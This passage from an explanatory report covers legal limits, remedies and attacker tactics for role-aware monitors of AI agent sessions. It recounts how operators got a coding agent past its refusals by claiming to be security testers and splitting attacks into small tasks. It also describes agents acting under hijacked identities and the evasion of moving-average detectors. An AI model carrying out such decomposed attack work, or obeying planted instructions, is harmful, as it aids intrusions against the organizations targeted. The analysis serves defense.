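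A monitor that checks whether an upload matches its ticket seems to fit that exclusion. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a monitor that keeps a risk score for every employee, because it profiles workers to protect assets. If managers also used the scores in appraisals, the company could no longer claim that protecting assets was the monitor's only purpose. The guidelines are still a draft, so it is too early to rely heavily on the exclusion.

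The Act has separate exceptions for minor uses, such as narrow procedural tasks. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace*, a law firm's summary, explains that these exceptions are unavailable to a high-risk system that profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating their reliability or behaviour. Another of the European Commission's examples is a courier company's system that detects parcels going off course and alerts only the employee in charge. It falls outside the high-risk category because it is there to support the workers, not to evaluate them. By analogy, a monitor that reports an agent's mistakes to the agent's user is more likely to fall outside the category than one that reports the user to the security team.

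The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for employment systems to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's updated *AI Act* (2025). Once the rules apply, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and assign competent people to oversee it. But the rules will cover a system already in use only if its design later changes significantly. A private company that installs a monitor before the rules apply and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore avoid them for years, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

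In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already generally bars decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions, such as when a contract makes the decision necessary, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. Pausing one upload probably isn't significant enough, but automatically suspending an engineer from essential systems for a month might be. A reviewer who approves every flag without looking wouldn't count as real human involvement.

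Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Guidance from EU data-protection authorities gives systematic monitoring of employees' computers and internet use as an example, so a company would probably need an assessment for a monitor that reads every agent session. The assessment has to consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, so an employer would have to justify using five years of past flags if a ticket check catches nearly as much.

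In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other federal laws cover age and disability. Title VII also prohibits some neutral practices that disproportionately harm one group, unless the employer shows that they are job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, an employee can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. A ticket check might be such an alternative. However, a dismissal more clearly causes enough harm to support a claim than a flag alone does.

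In April 2025, a presidential order told federal agencies to give such disparate-impact cases low priority, but it didn't repeal the law, and employees can still sue. Some states have added rules about software. California's regulations on automated employment decisions took effect in October 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in decisions such as discipline and firing in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and it requires them to tell employees when they use AI for these decisions.

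The law sometimes makes nationality relevant. US export controls can bar a defence contractor from sharing certain technical data with foreign nationals without a licence. The contractor should apply that rule through permissions on the files concerned, not by telling a monitor that foreign staff are riskier.

### Remedies and their limits

Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management, a commercial system for detecting insider threats, includes several possible remedies. One, which is on by default, replaces users' names with pseudonyms so reviewers can assess an alert without knowing whom it concerns. A first reviewer can do most of the review with just the person's duties, the ticket and the mismatch that caused the flag.

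Hiding employees' names from reviewers works poorly in small teams. If only one engineer is running a migration, every reviewer knows who it is. The agent's emails and file paths may also contain names. Reviewers can't withdraw from a friend's case if they don't know whose it is, so software has to check for conflicts of interest first. And because names are hidden only after the monitor raises a flag, hiding them can't help an employee whom the monitor flags too often.

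Purview also lets a company score some people more strictly because of their position, access or past violations. One option raises the scores of people who could do unusual damage, based partly on their rank and how many people report to them. This is the opposite of Kausar and colleagues' higher alert threshold for administrators. Purview's option fits better with the evidence on losses from executive fraud, but it carries the same risk of counting one fact twice.

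Separate thresholds are easiest to defend when they reflect job duties, as with a higher threshold for engineers' exports. A different threshold for each sex or ethnic group might equalize error rates, but it would treat individuals differently because of a protected trait, which discrimination law generally forbids. The company would do better to find out which evidence is causing the monitor's errors and replace it.

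Old flags should expire. Purview's adaptive protection feature, which tightens controls on people as their assigned risk level rises, can reset that level after a period between 5 and 30 days. A short period keeps one bad week from counting against someone for long, but a patient thief can wait for the reset. Counting upheld violations for longer and removing cleared flags from the score immediately would solve much of this problem. Investigators could still consult the older records, under separate access, when new evidence justifies it.

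People can't appeal a flag they don't know about. If the likely explanation is a missing ticket, it makes sense to tell the engineer immediately. In a suspected theft, early notice could give a thief time to destroy evidence, so the company might wait until the investigation ends. It should then tell the person what happened, let them correct the record, and have someone outside the original investigation hear any appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the company should also remove the flag from the monitor's data, or the same mistake will raise the person's next score.

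Audits of flag rates by group can reveal problems that no individual would notice. Suppose 100 employees of one ethnic group run 6,000 harmless sessions in three months. A false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 60 false flags, and a rate of 1.5% about 90. That difference is large enough to investigate, although the auditor must check whether a few people account for most of it. If one session in 10,000 involved misuse, the group would produce fewer than one case on average over the same period, so comparing recall between groups would again require staged misuse.

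An employer may also lack the data to do this. A new provision of the EU Act, *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), allows employers to use sensitive information such as ethnicity or health to look for bias, but only when other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough. They must restrict access to the information, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The provision doesn't require anyone to check for bias. A company can start with sex, age and nationality, which aren't specially protected and so fall under the ordinary data-protection rules. The ban on sharing makes it harder to give the sensitive data to an outside auditor, so the people checking the monitor for bias may well work for the company that runs it.

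## What happens when attackers use a legitimate role?

Audits and appeals protect honest staff, but they work only if the company knows whose conduct it is judging. An attacker who gets hold of a data engineer's role also gets whatever leniency the monitor shows data engineers. Attackers can get hold of a role in four main ways, and verifying roles stops only the first.

| Route | What the login system and directory show | Does a verified role stop it? |
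|---|---|---|
| Claiming a role in the request | The requester's actual role, or no account at all | Yes, if the monitor ignores the claim |
| Taking over an account | The account owner's role | No |
| Getting hired under a false identity | A real job, held under the wrong name | No |
| Hijacking an agent that works for someone | The role of the person the agent works for | No |

### Posing as a security tester

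In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group worked for the Chinese state. It targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work.

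Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by claiming to be employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms who were testing defences. (In Anthropic's shorter account, they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm.) They combined the false role with a decomposition attack, splitting each operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

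The attack's persistence eventually exposed the group. The group's behavior over time was therefore better evidence than the role it claimed, but the false role had already given it enough time to start the campaign.

Inside a company, checking the claimed role against the staff directory stops this route. Anthropic knows much less about its customers, and its closest equivalent to a directory is its verification tiers for security work. An unverified claim gains an attacker nothing under those tiers, but a well-funded group might then try to obtain a verified customer's account, which is the second route.

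### Taking over an account

ServiceNow sells software that companies use for work such as IT support, and some of its products include AI agents. In October 2025, the security firm AppOmni reported a flaw that let an outsider impersonate any user of an affected system with only that user's email address, without a password or second login step. Knowles (2026) explains in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* that agents then acted under the impersonated user's identity. An outsider posing as an administrator could have made an agent create new accounts with full privileges.

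ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts within a week of AppOmni's report. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026). In an attack, a monitor reading the agent's log would have seen an administrator making an ordinary administrative request, because the company's own software would have supplied the wrong role. A strict login page doesn't help much if a chat service connected to the same accounts lets people in without logging in.

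Attackers more often get into accounts with stolen passwords and other credentials, although breaches now start this way less often than they used to. Verizon's annual study of data breaches (2026) found that 31% began with an exploited software flaw, putting flaws ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Stolen credentials accounted for 13%, according to TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026). The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), so they predate the newest AI models.

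The 13% understates the problem because it counts only how intruders first got in. An intruder who enters through a flaw may steal a password afterwards. Two security vendors cite a figure of 39% from the Verizon study but disagree about what it covers. Passwork takes it as the share of all breaches that involve credential abuse at any stage, while SpyCloud applies it only to the category that Verizon calls system intrusion. An attack through the ServiceNow flaw would have counted as an exploited flaw, even though it would have posed the same problem for the monitor as a stolen password.

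### Getting hired

North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to 102 months in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. According to the Justice Department, the scheme brought in over $17 million. Chapman kept the companies' laptops at her home, so the workers appeared to be in the United States.

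In a case like this, the directory lists a real job under a false identity. The worker has a manager, assigned tasks and proper permissions. Since the salary is a main purpose of the scheme, most of what the worker asks an agent to do is presumably ordinary work, which builds up a clean history. The monitor faces much the same problem as with any other insider, and at best it can catch the theft itself. Checking identity documents carefully and handing over the laptop in person would probably help more than any change to the monitor.

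### The AI tool at Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that builds Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a tampered tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who the engineer's colleagues were, according to Constantin (2026), *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

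In September, the attackers compromised a second engineer's computer by posing as an employer. On 20 October, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. According to the Reuters report in The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), the thieves then used one developer's computer and the other's credentials to empty five wallets of one currency in four minutes.

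It is unclear what the attackers had the AI tool do. If they gave it instructions from the engineer's computer, the activity would have looked like an engineer using a company tool. If they planted instructions in something the tool read, this was prompt injection, and a monitor that tracked the source of every instruction might have detected that the engineer hadn't written them. In both cases, it would have been a mistake to trust the instructions because of the engineer's role.

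Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the victim's AI was the only new element in the attack. He considers the other steps, including an overly broad permission, familiar ones that needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Binance seems to agree that access had become too loose. Its co-chief executive, Yi He, said in November that the company had relaxed some staff permissions during its AI push and would now tighten them, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026).

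The attackers also appear to have chosen their targets by role. Few Binance engineers could reach the wallets directly, a person familiar with the theft told Reuters, and the attackers spent months getting to people who could. Attackers want an engineer's account for its access, and if a monitor is more lenient with engineers, they benefit from that even if they didn't know about it.

### When misuse moves to the engineers' accounts

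This preference changes the numbers in the data engineer example. The rule that exempted engineers caught 64 of the 80 monthly misuse cases outside engineering. If attackers take over engineers' accounts and half of those 80 cases move there, the same rule catches 32.

One response is to keep the exemption but have reviewers check a random 5% of engineers' bulk exports. Engineers' accounts now produce 48 malicious exports instead of 16, along with 9,996 harmless ones, so the reviews add about 500 false alarms and catch two or three malicious exports. The ticket check catches many more malicious exports with the same number of false alarms, provided that a quarter of malicious exports still match a ticket, as in the original example.

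| Rule | Caught before the move | Caught after the move | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every bulk export | 80 | 80 | About 10,950 |
| Exempt engineers | 64 | 32 | About 950 |
| Exempt engineers, but review a random 5% of their exports | 65 | 34 | About 1,450 |
| Flag engineers' exports that match no ticket | 76 | 68 | About 1,450 |

Flagging every export catches the same number of cases wherever the misuse moves, which is an advantage of act-only monitoring. The ticket check might do worse than it does in the table, because an intruder in the engineer's account can read the engineer's tickets. But even if all 32 exports that moved matched a ticket, the ticket check would still catch 44 cases.

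An attacker who has learned every rule still can't predict which exports will be randomly selected for human review. Random review gives little protection against a single large theft, since 95% of exports go through without one. But someone who makes 14 separate exports has about an even chance of having at least one reviewed.

The attackers' move also undermines the reasoning behind the exemption, because it raises the share of engineers' exports that are thefts from about one in 626 to about one in 209. A company that set its thresholds using last year's base rates would have to keep measuring those rates, because its own leniency could help change them.

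### Why checking in proportion to suspicion fails

A company that does random checks has to decide whom to check most often. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press studied this for places such as airports, where inspectors pick people at random and don't remember whom they have already searched.

Suppose exactly one of N people is guilty, and let pᵢ be the probability that it is person i. Each check picks person i with probability qᵢ, and a check always recognizes the guilty person. If person i is guilty, reaching them takes 1/qᵢ checks on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Averaging over everyone who might be guilty gives

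expected checks = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N.

If inspectors check everyone with equal probability, every qᵢ is 1/N. Each term is then N × pᵢ, and the total is N because the probabilities add up to 1. If they check people in proportion to suspicion, qᵢ equals pᵢ, so each of the N terms is 1 and the total is again N. They find a suspicious culprit sooner this way, but repeatedly searching suspicious people who are innocent uses up all the time they save.

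To find the best rule, consider shifting a tiny amount of checking, ε, from person j to person i. This lowers person i's term by about ε × pᵢ/qᵢ² and raises person j's by about ε × pⱼ/qⱼ². Under the best rule no such shift helps, so pᵢ/qᵢ² must be the same for everyone. It follows that qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ, and substituting this into the sum gives

smallest expected checks = (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √p_N)².

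Under this rule, as Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* explains, someone nine times as suspicious as a colleague should get three times as many checks.

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, and there is a 50% chance that the culprit is among 10 of them. Each of the 10 has a 5% chance of being the culprit, and each of the other 990 has a chance of about 0.05%. The square-root rule requires (10 × √0.05 + 990 × √0.000505)² checks, or about 600.

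| Rule | Share of checks on each of the 10 | Average checks if one of the 10 is guilty | Average checks if one of the 990 is guilty | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to suspicion | 5% | 20 | 1,980 | 1,000 |
| Square root of suspicion | 0.9% | 110 | 1,090 | 600 |

The figures for the 990 employees the company doesn't suspect matter most when attackers can choose whose account to take. An attacker who picks one of these employees goes undetected nearly twice as long under proportional checking as under uniform checking, but only 9% longer under the square-root rule. A company that expects attackers to choose freely should stay close to uniform checking. If its suspicions might be right, the square-root rule is a compromise that delays detection of these attackers only slightly.

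Press also considers checks that sometimes miss the culprit. If a check on person i would detect guilt with probability sᵢ, the best rule makes qᵢ proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ), so people whose misuse is harder to spot should get more checks. If reviewers would recognize only a quarter of the thefts by administrators, each administrator should get twice as many checks as an equally suspicious person whose thefts reviewers always recognize.

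The result depends on the inspectors not remembering whom they have checked. If they could work through a list, checking the 10 suspects first and nobody twice, they would need only about 256 checks on average. The result also depends on there being one culprit, on the probabilities being accurate, and on the culprit not reacting to the checking.

Several of these assumptions don't hold for a monitor that reads every session. It doesn't have to sample people, and the company can keep a record of each session that a reviewer has cleared. It also scores what people do, so a high score needn't come from a fixed suspicion about who they are. Press's result therefore doesn't count against reviewing the most suspicious sessions first, because each session needs only one review. The result does apply fairly well to random reviews on top of the monitor, because an engineer cleared in March may not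 be safe in April, especially if someone else has the account by then.

### A floor under suspicion

A company can make a stolen role less useful by letting role raise the suspicion score freely but never lower it past a set minimum:

final score = the larger of (action score + role adjustment) and the floor.

In the earlier example, a discount for rank brought an executive's upload of customer records down from 8 to 6, below the threshold of 7. If uploads of customer records to an unapproved address have a floor of 7, the monitor flags the upload whoever makes it. A routine query might have a floor of 2, so the monitor can still lower its score considerably when the engineer's job explains it.

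The floor should reflect the chance that somebody else is using the account, because the risk of an export can't be lower than the chance that an intruder made it, however honest the engineers are. After the move in the example, intruders make 32 of 10,044 exports, or about 1 in 314. That is far above the 1 in 5,000 at which a review became worthwhile in the earlier calculation, so the engineers' honesty can't justify ignoring their exports.

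A clean history shouldn't lower the score below the floor either, because an intruder who takes over an account also gets its history. But the company could let the score go lower if the ticket, table and destination address for the particular export all match, since an intruder who sends the records to the real supplier hasn't gained much.

However, a floor set at the threshold brings back false alarms. If it applied to every bulk export, it would restore the 10,000 monthly flags on engineers and make the role adjustment pointless. It works best for exports that match no ticket and for acts on the short list.

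### Checking who is behind the account

Evidence about the device and session can sometimes distinguish an intruder from the account's owner. Suppose 2% of engineers' harmless exports come from a device the company hasn't seen before, compared with 60% of intruders' exports. An unknown device then raises the odds that an export is an intruder's by a factor of 30, from 1:312 to about 1:10. Flagging only exports from unknown devices would catch 19 of the 32 intruder exports and cause about 200 false alarms.

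A program, not a language model, should compare the devices, because most of the language models in Flynt's test misjudged such evidence. The program also needs to cover every way into the account. AppOmni recommends requiring a second login step whenever an outside chat service links to a user's account. It also advises companies to approve agents before use and remove those no longer in use.

Device evidence would have been much weaker at Binance, where the attackers worked from the developers' own computers. It would also miss a fake employee whose company laptop sits in a house in Arizona, and it may make an ordinary travelling employee look like an intruder.

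Confirming a request through another channel works in some of these cases. Before a large export, someone could call the engineer on the number in the staff directory and ask whether they requested it. An engineer whose account or agent has been hijacked will say no. The channel has to be separate from the engineer's computer, because an intruder who controls the computer can answer messages on it. The company should also place the call itself, because a convincing face on a call someone else arranged is poor proof of identity. The Binance engineer who applied for the fake job, for example, had a video meeting with the supposed chief executive.

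A fake employee will confirm their own request, so a second person still needs to approve it. Either check has to happen before the action, because the first Binance wallets were empty within four minutes.

### Slow changes to normal behaviour

A patient intruder, or an insider who knows how the detector works, can gradually shift a moving average like Kausar and colleagues' until theft looks normal.

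The company can protect against this by keeping a second baseline that doesn't move, taken from a period that somebody has reviewed. It can then add up small excesses over time. With x for this week's exports, the running total is

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + x − normal level − allowance).

If an engineer normally makes 10 exports a week and the allowance is 2, weeks of 13, 14, 15 and 16 exports add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the total. A company that investigates when the total reaches 10 would do so in the fourth week. All four weeks are well below the 22 exports that looked very unusual in the earlier example. If an honest engineer's weekly exports vary independently with a spread of 3, a false alarm would occur roughly once every eight or nine years.

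Legitimate work can also depart from an employee's baseline, and a long migration would set off the alarm. A manager could confirm the new duties and start a new baseline, unless the intruder is using the manager's account. A fixed baseline also can't help with someone who was dishonest from the first day, so the company needs limits that apply to everyone, such as a maximum number of records per export.

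### After the first break-in

Binance replaced one engineer's computer in June, but the attackers kept what they had learned about the wallet team. In that situation, an employee's role is a good reason for more suspicion. The company could lower the flagging threshold for the whole team for a few months and explain why, so nobody takes the extra flags as an accusation. The team would get more false alarms, but these are easier to defend when the extra scrutiny has a known cause and an end date.

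Such a warning depends on people reporting their mistakes. Segal notes that an employee who ran a malicious file during a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. He proposes promising in advance that nobody will be punished for such a report. He does not know whether this happened at Binance. A monitor's operators could learn from an early report which account to distrust, even when all its verified details still look right.

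The company also needs a quick way to withdraw an agent's or an employee's authority. During the theft, Binance had to build new procedures for revoking permissions, and the last unauthorized transfer went out nearly four hours after the first.
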